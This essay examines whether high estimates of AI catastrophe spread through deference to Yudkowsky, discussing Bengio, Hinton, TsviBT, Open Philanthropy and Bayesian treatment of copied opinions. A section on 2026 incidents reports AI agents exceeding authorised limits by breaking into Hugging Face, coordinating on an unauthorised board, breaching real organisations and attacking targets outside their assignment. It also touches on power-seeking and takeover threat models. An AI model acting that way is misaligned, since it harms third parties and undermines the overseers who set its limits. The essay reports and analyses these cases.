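Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the people who best fit this description. They shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI.

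Bengio knew the argument for worry years before it changed what he did. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a preprint of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of machines whose aims differ from their own. Bengio understood the argument intellectually, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and kept trying to build it.

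When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to give neural networks. OpenAI had probably changed little in the basic design beyond adding computing power, training and data, whereas his own papers had argued that such systems lacked some necessary ingredients. He was also working on a method that he thought might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He started reading more about AI safety only after that, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

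So evidence about how fast AI was improving changed his mind first, and few people were better placed to judge that evidence. He had less expertise on whether people could control such systems, and there he drew on other people's work. In his essay's acknowledgements he thanks David Krueger, the Montreal professor who has criticised AI safety's isolation from academia, so by that summer he was certainly talking to people who worried about catastrophe. But such people had been voicing their worries for a long time without persuading him much.

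Bengio also had little to gain by becoming alarmed. He told TIME, for its article *Yoshua Bengio*, that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sets out the arguments, first of all for himself, because he would have liked someone to convince him that there was no need to worry. The first point on his list is that many experts agree superhuman abilities could arrive within a few years, so even he gives other people's opinions some weight. The website of *If Anyone Builds It* still quotes his 2023 estimate of around a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

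Hinton changed his mind in the same months. He had thought that AI smarter than people was thirty to fifty years away or more. In March 2023, CBS asked him for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He said it was between 0 and 100%, and then that it was "not inconceivable" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, 2023). He left Google that May and began to warn about the danger more openly.

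One of Hinton's reasons comes from comparing computers with brains, as Bengio reports from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May. Computers calculate exactly, and they can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits a second. Hinton argued that these advantages will make AI systems superhuman once they use the same principles as human intelligence. Another reason is that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. According to ZME Science, the only example he could think of was a baby controlling its mother, which he said took a lot of evolution to produce.

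None of this requires trusting Yudkowsky, though some of the ideas may still have reached Hinton from the founders' circle. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a session in which Hinton argued that AI systems will come to protect themselves and seek more power as a means to their goals. This is close to instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky took as established in *AGI Ruin*. But Hinton could have picked up the argument from someone else and still judged it for himself.

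Hinton had heard Yudkowsky's conclusion and didn't adopt it. In the 2024 video where he put his own estimate above 50%, he gave Yudkowsky's confidence as 99.999%. MIRI corrects this on the website for If Anyone Builds It, calling that degree of confidence "insane". On the same page, MIRI quotes Hinton's figure of more than 50% but leaves out his lower one. In the session that Digital Watch summarises, Hinton gave a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years. TechSpot quotes him giving 10–20% for an AI takeover, and in 2026 he was still calling such figures guesses.

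Bengio and Hinton are only partly independent of each other. Bengio credits Hinton with part of the argument, and both reacted to the same few AI systems, so they are closer to one and a half independent witnesses than to two. Choosing only examples of people who became alarmed would also skew the evidence. LeCun had the same training, saw the same systems and remained unworried, so anyone who counts Bengio and Hinton as evidence for alarm has to count him as evidence against it.

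Their changes of mind still have some value as evidence. Garfinkel argues that people who were dismissive at first and later came round have given some evidence of open-mindedness, which a pioneer has had less chance to give. His example is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, who publicly dismissed the danger, changed his mind, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. Karnofsky worked much closer to the effective altruist community than Bengio and Hinton did, so his case is a weaker test of whether people reach these views without its influence.

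Bengio's 20% and Hinton's 10–20% are alarming by any normal standard, and Hinton's private figure of more than 50% makes him a pessimist in the sense used here. Neither came close to Yudkowsky's view. Bengio rejects near-certainty outright, writing that "expressing certainty of upcoming doom" is incompatible with the open-mindedness that uncertain evidence demands. These two cases show that people can become very worried without deferring to the founders, but they give no example of someone independently becoming almost sure of catastrophe.

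### What the 2026 incidents added

When Bengio and Hinton changed their minds, the case for danger was based mostly on forecasts about future systems, but in 2026 there were incidents to examine.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own systems. In August, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Its investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

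Later that July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* described an experiment by Britain's AI Security Institute on a pre-release version of OpenAI's newest flagship model. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, without being asked, by tampering with software the targets relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

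A sceptic who has never read Yudkowsky can assess these events. Capable systems went beyond what people had authorised in order to do well at a task, and large numbers of them cooperated to do so. When AI Impacts interviewed Hilton, he said this kind of evidence was missing. Most people will still have to trust the investigators, and METR itself grew out of an organisation that Christiano founded. But Hugging Face was the victim, and OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial reasons to say as little as possible, so the main facts don't depend on people who were already convinced of doom.

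The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test would score them, not to gain power over people. Anthropic had configured its tests badly, and the British experiment was a simulation. In each case people found out and were able to respond. The incidents show that present systems will sometimes break out of their limits, but people still dispute whether developers can correct this before systems become strong enough to defeat everyone.

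If these incidents were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, someone who put the risk at 10% should raise that to about 18%. Raising it to 95% would be justified only if the incidents were 171 times as likely. That seems far too much to claim, because one would expect careless testing and systems that exploit loopholes even if engineers eventually fix the problem.

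The pessimist and the optimist can also read the same events differently. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July attack, which gives a little support to the blogger's hope that near misses will make people stop. But only one company paused, and the blogger's hope was for a much larger response, a worldwide ban. The blogger told Harms that the alarm he had in mind might be the first murder by an AI or a long-running criminal enterprise, and the July attack was probably less serious than either. Harms expects governments to respond to a serious warning by racing to build such systems themselves.

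### Whether informed people disagreed

Defenders of high estimates sometimes add that there has been little intelligent disagreement. They say that famous scientists who dismiss the danger suggest unplugging the machine or ask why it would want to be evil, which shows that these scientists haven't encountered the basic arguments. If almost everybody who had studied the case accepted it, that would be strong evidence that the arguments had persuaded them.

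But silence from experts is evidence only if they would have spoken up when they disagreed. In a comment that prompted the LessWrong post *How seriously should we take the hypothesis that LW is just wrong*, 1a3orn argued that many machine learning engineers had little reason to. 1a3orn wrote that, from a distance, these engineers see a field with long-running disagreements about basic matters and theories that have mostly failed to yield concrete predictions different from what everyone else expects. They also expect the field to carry on however well they criticise any one part of it. An engineer who sees the field this way will probably go back to her own work without recording her disagreement.

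One reader replied that people on LessWrong were unusually open to criticism, and that a strong argument against even a small part of the case would change minds. Harms's correction after 1a3orn's objection is a modest example, though he corrected only one section and did not change his conclusion.

Harms lists several routes to disaster that the blogger's five stages leave out, including a single rogue AI that holds humanity hostage and a gradual loss of control through economic competition. If he is right about those routes, refuting one of them should lower his estimate only a little. Even if that small change is justified, it will look to a critic as though nothing she says makes any difference, which explains why few people would spend months trying to refute him.

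Informed critics have taken part in the debate. The economist Robin Hanson has argued about these questions for many years. In the discussion under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one participant complains that the other side shows only that disaster is logically possible, relies on several unlikely assumptions to do so, and offers no better basis than historical trends for estimating rates of change. His opponent replies that some possible AI designs could plan their way to almost any outcome and would be fairly simple. Both sides knew the arguments well. When The Conversation asked five experts in 2025 whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no and gave detailed answers.

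Much of the informed disagreement is about how large the danger is. Christiano accepts many of Yudkowsky's premises but thinks catastrophe far less likely than he does, and the blogger urged his readers to consider working on alignment after estimating the risk at 2.6%. The people who know the arguments best have therefore reached very different estimates from much the same material. This fits the view that the arguments persuaded many of them to worry, but makes it harder to believe that the arguments alone led anyone to an estimate of 99%.

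## Pessimists' own complaints about deference

People who expect AI to kill everyone complain about deference too, and Yudkowsky did so before Garfinkel criticised him. Garfinkel acknowledges in a footnote to *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky isn't asking people to defer to him, has spent a huge amount of time setting out his views so that others can judge them on their merits, and has often expressed concern about excessive deference.

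The two sides object to different things, though. Garfinkel thinks newcomers who trust Yudkowsky become more frightened than they should be. Yudkowsky and people close to him mostly complain that even a correct estimate is of little use to someone who has copied it, because she lacks the reasoning she would need to decide what to do next or when to change her mind. Yudkowsky also accuses a powerful funder of promoting estimates he considers far too low.

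### Yudkowsky on people who nod along

Near the end of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he worked out the dangers of AI "using the null string as input". A null string is an empty piece of text, so he means that nobody had to argue him into it. He finds it hard to hope for real alignment work from anyone who waited for someone else to persuade them. He writes that reading his list of dangers and agreeing with it can't make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write such a list from scratch, without prompting. He had left the list unwritten for about five years while he did other things, and nobody else published one in that time.

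Yudkowsky's complaint rests on an argument about how people learn that a problem is hard. Young scientists usually start out optimistic, ignore the older ones who warn them, and become cynical when their theories fail. The next generation then learns from their failures. If the first serious failure in building superintelligence kills everyone, no one will be left to become a cynical veteran, so researchers have to foresee the difficulties. Suppose there are twenty fatal difficulties and Yudkowsky has found fifteen. A thousand researchers who have learned his fifteen perfectly will still miss the other five, unless some of the researchers can find difficulties on their own.

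Yudkowsky is sure that some of his own analysis is wrong, and he thinks noticing and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. He therefore thinks people who needed him to persuade them are unlikely to correct him, so their agreement doesn't reassure him. For the same reason, he took it as a bad sign that he was still the one writing the list 21 years after he started. He thinks the field as a whole can't tell real progress from the appearance of it, and that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

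This is a test of research ability, and many people who fail it could still have good reasons for their estimates. Garfinkel wants to know whether people were persuaded by arguments or deferred to authority. Someone might have carefully assessed every item in *AGI Ruin* without being able to write it, just as a reader can check a proof she could never have found.

The lack of a rival list is also weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. He allows that somebody might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up clearly, though he doubts it. A commenter suggests another explanation, which is that many alignment researchers don't share Yudkowsky's expectation of a sudden takeoff. They think smaller disasters will give warning and no project will be far ahead. Someone who had thought hard about that future would have written a different list, and Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano had already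 argued for something like that view in the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

Yudkowsky also writes in a way that could encourage the deference he dislikes. He complains about effective altruists who are too "modest" to trust their own judgement when respected people seem to believe something full of holes. But he also writes that every plan anyone proposes falls apart as soon as he points out its flaws, and that funders can't tell good work from bad unless he looks over their shoulders. A newcomer who believes this would have reason to ask for his opinion and would find it hard to trust her own.

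### What a copied belief lacks

The LessWrong writer TsviBT gives the fullest list of the problems with deference in *Dangers of deference*, which he wrote in September 2022, less than three months after Garfinkel's post. By 2016 he was working on decision theory, the study of how rational agents should choose. *Dangers of deference* gives no probability of catastrophe, so he may not count as a pessimist in the sense used here, but he regards Yudkowsky as the best strategic thinker on the danger.

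TsviBT accepts that deferring often makes sense, since other people know more about most things. His main worry is that a copied belief arrives without the reasons behind it, so the holder can't update it properly or use it to plan. Suppose a student copied Yudkowsky's 50% in the early 2010s without learning how much his case relied on a sudden takeoff. Over the next decade, AI improves gradually, using more and more computing power. Someone who knew the reasoning could ask whether this weakens it, or whether other arguments make up the difference. The student can only wait for Yudkowsky to announce a new figure, and if he raises it to nearly 100%, she will copy that too without knowing why it changed.

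A student who copied a 5% estimate from a moderate would be just as stuck. TsviBT's objection applies whether or not the number is accurate, while Garfinkel's applies only if it is too high.

Deference can also make people less curious. If someone is going to adopt another person's conclusion anyway, learning more seems pointless, so she looks for less information and her whole group finds out less about the world. She may also find it discouraging to act on a belief when she can't fully see why the action is good. When many people defer, TsviBT expects them to count the same evidence several times and make the same mistakes together. He adds that these problems get worse when people choose whom to trust by looking at whom others already trust.

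Deference can spread beliefs that the leader doesn't hold, because followers often guess what a leader believes from what she does. If she softens her public statements to keep good relations with politicians, her followers may sincerely adopt the softened version, which nobody reached by reasoning and which she doesn't believe herself. TsviBT also thinks that allocating money on the basis of borrowed opinions leaves openings for hype, fraud and people who want power.

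TsviBT's list describes how deference could do harm, but he gives no cases or figures to show how often it does. One reader replied that deferring saves a lot of effort and probably makes one's beliefs more accurate, provided one defers to mainstream thinkers and not contrarians. That condition is close to Garfinkel's advice, and it would rule out deferring to Yudkowsky.

### "Mainly because Yudkowsky"

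In *The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025), TsviBT gives himself as an example. When people asked him in about 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would say that a better theory would show what kinds of agents are possible and which ones would keep the same goals after reflecting on them, and that this would help people work out how to set an AI's values. He still thinks this is true and useful, but he wishes he had said that he was doing it "mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics.

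The admission weakens one defence of high estimates, that people who can explain their reasons in detail must have been persuaded by them. TsviBT could explain his reasons and believed them, but he now says that they weren't the main cause of what he did. An interviewer who asked him about the arguments in 2016 would probably have concluded that he wasn't deferring. However, this is one person's memory from nine years later, and it is about his choice of research topic. He doesn't say that he took his estimate of the danger from Yudkowsky.

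TsviBT thinks this kind of copying did a lot of harm. In his view, the people trying to prevent catastrophe followed Yudkowsky and put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", his term for convincing everyone not to build AGI. He doesn't blame Yudkowsky alone, and describes it as a failure that many people shared because they were deferring to the same source.

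The timing fits, since MIRI moved its main effort to public communication only in early 2024. But deference needn't be the whole explanation. People who are good at mathematics tend to prefer mathematical problems, and a campaign to ban AGI would have sounded bizarre to most governments in 2016. TsviBT himself credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone to create a chance of social victory, by building the community around LessWrong. Another commenter doubted that the community had helped, because it also drew many talented young people into building AI. TsviBT thought this plausible, but asked who could have predicted it in 2006 or 2010.

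He makes a similar complaint about timelines, people's estimates of when AGI will arrive. Most of the money and effort spent on reducing the risk is based on the assumption that AGI will arrive in less than a decade. TsviBT thinks this is somewhat overconfident, and that fewer people have reached the conclusion for themselves than it seems. He would like people to admit when they are relying on somebody else, so that he could criticise that person's reasons and not "an amorphous unaccountable ooze". This complaint is much closer to Garfinkel's worry. Someone who believes AGI is very near will usually give a higher probability of catastrophe in the next decade, and TsviBT suspects many people believe it because everyone around them does.

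### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor who has also worked on decision theory, objected to TsviBT's description of Yudkowsky as the best strategic thinker on the subject. He listed what he saw as Yudkowsky's mistakes:

- He aimed for a technological solution without worrying enough that this would inspire others to try the same.
- He thought that a small team could win a race to build AI while also doing the extra work of making it safe.
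- He expected faster progress than the problems allowed, even in decision theory, which Dai considers far from solved about 16 years later.
- He still concentrates on takeover by misaligned AI and neglects many other ways in which AI could lead to disaster.

Dai says these seemed like obvious mistakes at the time, and that he wrote posts and comments arguing against them. He also holds Yudkowsky largely responsible for other people's deference, because Yudkowsky wrote very confidently and didn't explicitly push back when people relied on him too much. Dai thinks anyone who planned to spend a career on AI safety could have become an expert on these questions before following anybody.

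TsviBT answered that each of these questions would take at least a career to master, and that he certainly couldn't have done it when he was "just a kid" starting out. Yudkowsky had worked on the problem for more than 20 years, and his early writing supplied much of the background that everyone else used. TsviBT thought it unfair to compare Yudkowsky with an even better version of himself rather than with a world in which he had never written anything.

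Dai then suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background but less good at choosing a strategy, and that people had deferred to him too much on strategy. TsviBT thought that being good at explaining the background was strong evidence of being good at choosing a strategy. He also thought that Yudkowsky could be the best strategist available and still get far too much deference. His complaint was that people had deferred to the best person available and the results were still bad.

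By this point the two men were partly talking past each other. Dai believed that TsviBT was justifying deference to Yudkowsky, and TsviBT grew angry at having to deny it repeatedly. He pointed out that he had told dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer. Dai accepted that he had partly misunderstood, but his mistake was understandable, because TsviBT's essay had said that people could avoid the failure by saying they were deferring, without having to stop. Dai thought many people could and should simply have deferred less to Yudkowsky.

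Dai also asked why TsviBT and others had deferred, and why they hadn't noticed the mistakes. He wondered whether the reason was their age, human nature, or being paid by an organisation Yudkowsky had founded. TsviBT called this a good question but off-topic. He replied that nobody can avoid deferring altogether, that people naturally want to share their tribe's view of what matters, and that he had thought being paid increased his obligation not to defer. He then banned Dai from commenting on his posts for "grossly negligent reading comprehension", a description he later withdrew as unfair.

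Dai seems to have the better argument about careers. TsviBT is right that nobody can investigate everything, but Dai was talking about people who had chosen this subject as their life's work, and TsviBT had been urging such people to become experts on key questions. Dai's list of alleged mistakes is less conclusive. His old posts could show that someone saw these as mistakes at the time, but some are still in dispute. For example, concentrating on misaligned AI is an error only if the other dangers are comparably large. Mistakes are also much easier to recognise in hindsight.

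Dai's complaint about Yudkowsky's style seems to conflict with Garfinkel's footnote, since Garfinkel credits Yudkowsky with often warning against deference and Dai says he didn't push back. Both could be right, because a writer can warn against deference in general without telling his own admirers that they are deferring, and readers may notice his confidence more than his warnings.

### Did moderate estimates spread the same way?

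The opposite complaint is that low estimates have authority behind them too. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, set out the version he had been giving privately and asked people to refute it. He thought that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and effective altruists, particularly those in Oxford, had been badly wrong to expect AGI so late and to think it so unlikely to kill everyone. He believed that these views had controlled funding and that their supporters had promoted them at the expense of "saner beliefs".

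His main examples were two reports by Open Philanthropy staff. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation powerful AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain and evolution, and reached a median date about 30 years away. Joe Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into stages and multiplied their probabilities to reach about 5%, a method that Yudkowsky considers a fallacy. He recalled staff telling MIRI in person that these reports represented Open Philanthropy's views, and that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on premises like those in the reports.

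Yudkowsky compares the situation to a sinking ship. He is shouting at the passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a few are starting to listen. Then a man in a much more expensive suit announces that, in his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. The passengers trust him because he looks respectable, and his reputation makes them too calm. Garfinkel had the opposite fear, that Yudkowsky's reputation made people too frightened.

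Several people replied that Yudkowsky had the facts partly wrong, at least about Oxford. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord had asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for the arrival of AGI without seeing one another's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, only 17 years ahead, but the dates span 55 years, which doesn't look like a group repeating one official view. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, admitted that his own timelines had been wrong but said that people shouldn't treat him as a stand-in for Oxford. These replies do less to answer the complaint about estimates of doom, because MacAskill gives Ord's figure as 10%, which is within the range that Yudkowsky was complaining about.

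Open Philanthropy's own views were closer to Yudkowsky's description. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre funded by Open Philanthropy, and knew something of the funder's internal thinking, agreed that "30 years and 10%" was a fair summary of its views in about 2020. But the researcher didn't think it had set out to promote them. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also thought Yudkowsky was overstating a real difference, had seen the reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public. Yudkowsky accepted that the people who wrote them were earnest, but thought they had underestimated how hard it is to form beliefs "that aren't influenced by what plays well with our funders and friends".

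Others denied that the median estimates had determined the spending. A commenter who had overseen Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 said they had spent a lot of time asking what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained, and that a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 had seemed enough to justify urgent action. Another commenter thought most of the safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risks than the official figures, but acknowledged having backed up only some of their claims. Yudkowsky was unimpressed. He thinks a funder who says the danger is probably distant and won't kill everyone, but offers money just in case, mostly gets papers that do more harm than good.

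None of this yet shows that anyone copied the estimates. Yudkowsky suspects that researchers know where their money comes from, and that people who say what funders want to hear are more likely to be funded. That would push published estimates towards the funder's view, but it isn't quite deference, because a researcher who lowers her stated figure to please a donor may privately believe something else. Her readers could still mistake her statement for an independent opinion.

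The Berkeley researcher had some evidence against this. They had once asked someone from Open Philanthropy for the organisation's view on something, and the person had refused to answer in case grantees adjusted their own beliefs to match. The researcher found this frustrating and argued that the centre's staff were too opinionated to be swayed, but conceded that researchers might have conformed anyway. They also thought that some communities had certainly deferred a lot to Open Philanthropy, more because people there regarded its staff as good thinkers than because it had money. They told Yudkowsky that there was "a ton of deference" to him among rationalists for similar reasons, and that both groups tended to underestimate how much they deferred.

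This is probably the most useful remark in the thread, because it combines the two complaints. If the researcher is right, a high estimate from a rationalist and a low one from an effective altruist may both be partly borrowed from other people, and neither camp can discredit the other just by pointing out its deference. The remark is still an impression, without figures to show which group defers more.

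Yudkowsky offered a checkable example, suggesting that a funder could hire superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, and get the low estimates of AI progress it wanted. Another participant pointed out that the forecasters had disagreed widely with Open Philanthropy. In 2020 Cotra's report predicted that someone would spend $1 billion training a single AI system by 2025. In 2022 superforecasters expected the largest such projects to cost only $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. If they had been trying to agree with the funder, they should have predicted much faster progress.

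Yudkowsky replied that the funder might have secretly wanted disagreement in that direction. The funder had run a contest for critiques of its views, and he said that all the prize money went to entries arguing for later dates and lower risk. The other participant answered that it was equally plausible that a dysfunctional funder would want forecasters with more extreme views, to make its own look moderate. An explanation that would fit any forecast can't be tested by looking at the forecasts. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying the forecasters might have delivered "an honest terrible report".

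A better example of how authority could have kept estimates low comes from a LessWrong commenter, who recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and ignore the danger. If that is accurate, anyone who relied on the public statements of people around the funder was missing the views of some of the most alarmed people. TsviBT describes this risk of copying what a trusted person says in public instead of what she thinks.

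None of this settles whether the moderate estimates were mistaken. The EA Forum user titotal pointed out that neither AGI nor the catastrophe has happened, so nobody can yet score the probabilities. The researcher Matthew Barnett added that Cotra was predicting AI that would raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year, which is far more demanding than many definitions of AGI, and that his own median date for this was still about 2045. Yudkowsky answers that Cotra's method was invalid whatever the outcome. That may be true, but a critic would have to show it by examining the method, just as Garfinkel's critics wanted him to examine the arguments for doom.

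### Moderates who are privately more worried

Some people have described how deference changes their own estimates. The clearest case is Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog), who works on AI grants at Open Philanthropy. He writes in *lukeprog's quick takes* that since 2010 his own view has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all their power. But his all-things-considered view, which includes comparisons with other kinds of events and partial deference to many people who have thought about the subject, is more agnostic and hasn't consistently been above "probably".

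Like Hinton, lukeprog is a pessimist before he defers and closer to a moderate afterwards. Yudkowsky thinks effective altruists use cautious language largely because of what they can say in polite company. lukeprog disagrees, and attributes the caution to how confident anyone can reasonably be about poorly understood technologies. Even so, it would be a mistake to count his agnostic view as one more independent opinion against Yudkowsky, because his independent impression is much closer to Yudkowsky's than his final view is.

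A commenter under *Broad Timelines*, an EA Forum post, says in a footnote that deferring to others makes their median date for the arrival of powerful AI slightly later, but also raises the probability they give to very early dates. They usually report figures closer to their own view, to avoid starting deference cascades, but say they can't fully separate the two views because their own comes from talking to many different people.

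Yudkowsky would rather people exchanged fewer numbers. In the thread about Open Philanthropy, he complained that people had been trading timelines like astrological signs and had now moved on to "trading made-up numbers for p(doom)". He has some reason to dislike the habit, since Hinton attributed an estimate of 99.999% to him, and anyone who adopted it would have been copying a belief he doesn't hold.

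## What copying and selection do to a group's estimate

Pessimists and moderates each accuse the other side of repeating a few people's estimates, and both may be partly right. The harm from this repetition depends on how people combine the estimates they hear. Someone who treats every repeated opinion as new evidence can become far more certain than the person it came from, while someone who averages the opinions will only move towards that person's estimate. A group can also have a high average estimate without any copying, because worried people are more likely to join it.

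### Counting one judgement three times

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A 10% chance of catastrophe is odds of 1:9. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence would be if catastrophe were coming than if it weren't.

Suppose a newcomer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, then learns that a careful researcher expects it. She thinks he would be four times as likely to expect catastrophe if it were coming as if it were not. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%.

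She then meets two more researchers who agree with him. If each of them worked it out separately and is as reliable as he is, she should multiply her odds by four twice more, which gives 64:9, or about 88%. But if both took the view from him, she should stay at 31%, because going higher would count one judgement three times.

Copying exaggerates reassurance in the same way. If the researcher had concluded that AI was safe, with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, her odds would fall to 1:36, or about 2.7%. If she also counted his two followers, they would fall to 1:576, or about 0.17%. As before, her odds would be wrong by a factor of sixteen, although the difference is only about 2.5 percentage points.

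This can happen without anyone trying to mislead her, since the two followers may believe what they tell her and may have forgotten where they first heard it.

### Whether a follower's agreement adds anything

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a formal argument for staying at 31%. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is right whenever the guru is, and so is exactly as reliable. But Goldman argues that her agreement supports the guru's view only if she would be more likely to agree when he is right than when he is wrong. A blind follower agrees either way, so the likelihood ratio for her agreement is 1 and the estimate should not change.

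This holds even if the follower doesn't accept everything the guru says. If she accepts 80% of the guru's true claims and 80% of the false ones, the ratio is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1.

Someone who listens critically does add evidence. Say a colleague studies the first researcher's reasons, and would accept them 90% of the time if catastrophe were coming but only 30% of the time if it weren't. Her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the newcomer's odds should rise from 4:9 to 12:9, or about 57%. Goldman describes two ways a person's agreement can add evidence. She can reach the conclusion by a separate route, like a second eyewitness, or she can hear someone's reasons, think of objections he never considered, and find that they fail. Only the separate route passes Yudkowsky's test in *AGI Ruin*, which is whether someone could have written the list of dangers unprompted. By Goldman's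 argument, the agreement of a reader who tried hard to refute the list and couldn't is also some evidence.

So the larger camp doesn't always have the better evidence. Goldman wouldn't advise a layperson to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions. He also points out that two people in the same field who have never influenced each other have often learned from the same person.

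Other philosophers have challenged the rule that dependent opinions add nothing. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the rule isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey made another case against the rule in a 2013 chapter of *The Epistemology of Disagreement*.

Zach Barnett illustrates the argument of *Belief Dependence* with a story about cheating in a logic exam. You can't solve a problem, so you look at the answers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. Most people would count this as one opinion against one.

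Lackey thinks the weight of Chad's agreement with Beth depends on how he copied her. If he checked Beth's answer before writing it down, his agreement counts. If he only satisfied himself that Beth was good at logic, it still counts for something, because you now have his judgement that she is reliable. If he would have copied anybody, his answer counts for nothing, but Lackey says this is because he is being irrational and so isn't the equal of the other two. She concludes that we don't need a special rule about dependence.

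Her point about checking the person seems right, but Chad's agreement would also pass Goldman's test. Suppose the question has two possible answers, and Beth is equally likely to be good at logic, and so right 90% of the time, or to be just guessing. Her answer alone is then 70% likely to be right. Chad copies a good student 90% of the time and a guesser half the time, so his copying her raises the chance that she is good to 64% and the chance that her answer is right to about 76%. Agreement from more students who assessed her separately would raise the chance that her answer is right further, but never above 90%, because Beth is right only 90% of the time even if she is good.

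Yudkowsky's followers are in a similar position. If a thousand of them had separately assessed him and decided he was an excellent judge of AI risk, that would be good evidence that he is one. But it would give us no more reason to expect catastrophe than one excellent judge's estimate would.

The assessments would also have to be separate, which is harder in a close community. In a later chapter, *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) criticises the idea that a layperson should replace her own reasons with an expert's word whenever she conscientiously judges that she will do better by trusting the expert. Lackey objects that someone raised in an insular group will make that judgement using beliefs the group gave her. A newcomer who learned from Yudkowsky's essays what good reasoning looks like, and then concluded that he reasons well, has a milder form of the same problem.

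Barnett accepts much of Lackey's argument but defends the rule with a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people go by the way a chicken struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says that a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions all use the same method and their answers together are no more evidence than one person's. Barnett proposes that agreement counts only to the extent that you couldn't have predicted it.

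The chicken example raises a problem for the reply that people were persuaded by arguments. A hundred people could each work carefully through *AGI Ruin* and find it convincing without deferring to Yudkowsky. But if his case contains a flaw that is hard to see, most of them will probably miss it, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions would be. The same is true of a hundred sceptics who all extrapolate from past technologies.

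### Averages and the size of a crowd

One of Garfinkel's commenters complained that people in the community average one another's conclusions. If some of those conclusions are copies, averaging is at least safer than multiplying, because copying gives the source too much weight but can't move the average beyond the source's own estimate. Suppose one person in a group of ten says 90% and the others say 10%. Their average is 18%. If four of the nine copy the pessimist, the average rises to 50%, and if all nine do, it rises to 90%.

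Copying alone can't make a group nearly certain of doom unless someone influential was nearly certain to begin with, or an estimate was exaggerated in the copying, as when Hinton credited Yudkowsky with 99.999%. Yudkowsky was nearly certain, so the pessimists' high estimates could still have spread by deference.

When people's opinions rest on independent evidence, averaging has the opposite fault and understates what they know together. If three people each moved from 10% to 31% on independent evidence, that evidence combined would justify 88%, though their average is still 31%. But people who worry about AI have mostly read the same arguments and watched the same systems improve, so the group probably has far fewer separate pieces of evidence than members.

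A small amount of deference can also add up. Suppose a newcomer puts the risk at 10%, hears a respected colleague say 90% every month, and each time moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards his estimate. After 20 months she is at about 80%. No single step looks unreasonable, but she has responded twenty times to the same unchanged opinion. Garfinkel suspected that people drift towards the beliefs of those they respect, and this is one way that could happen without anyone deciding to defer.

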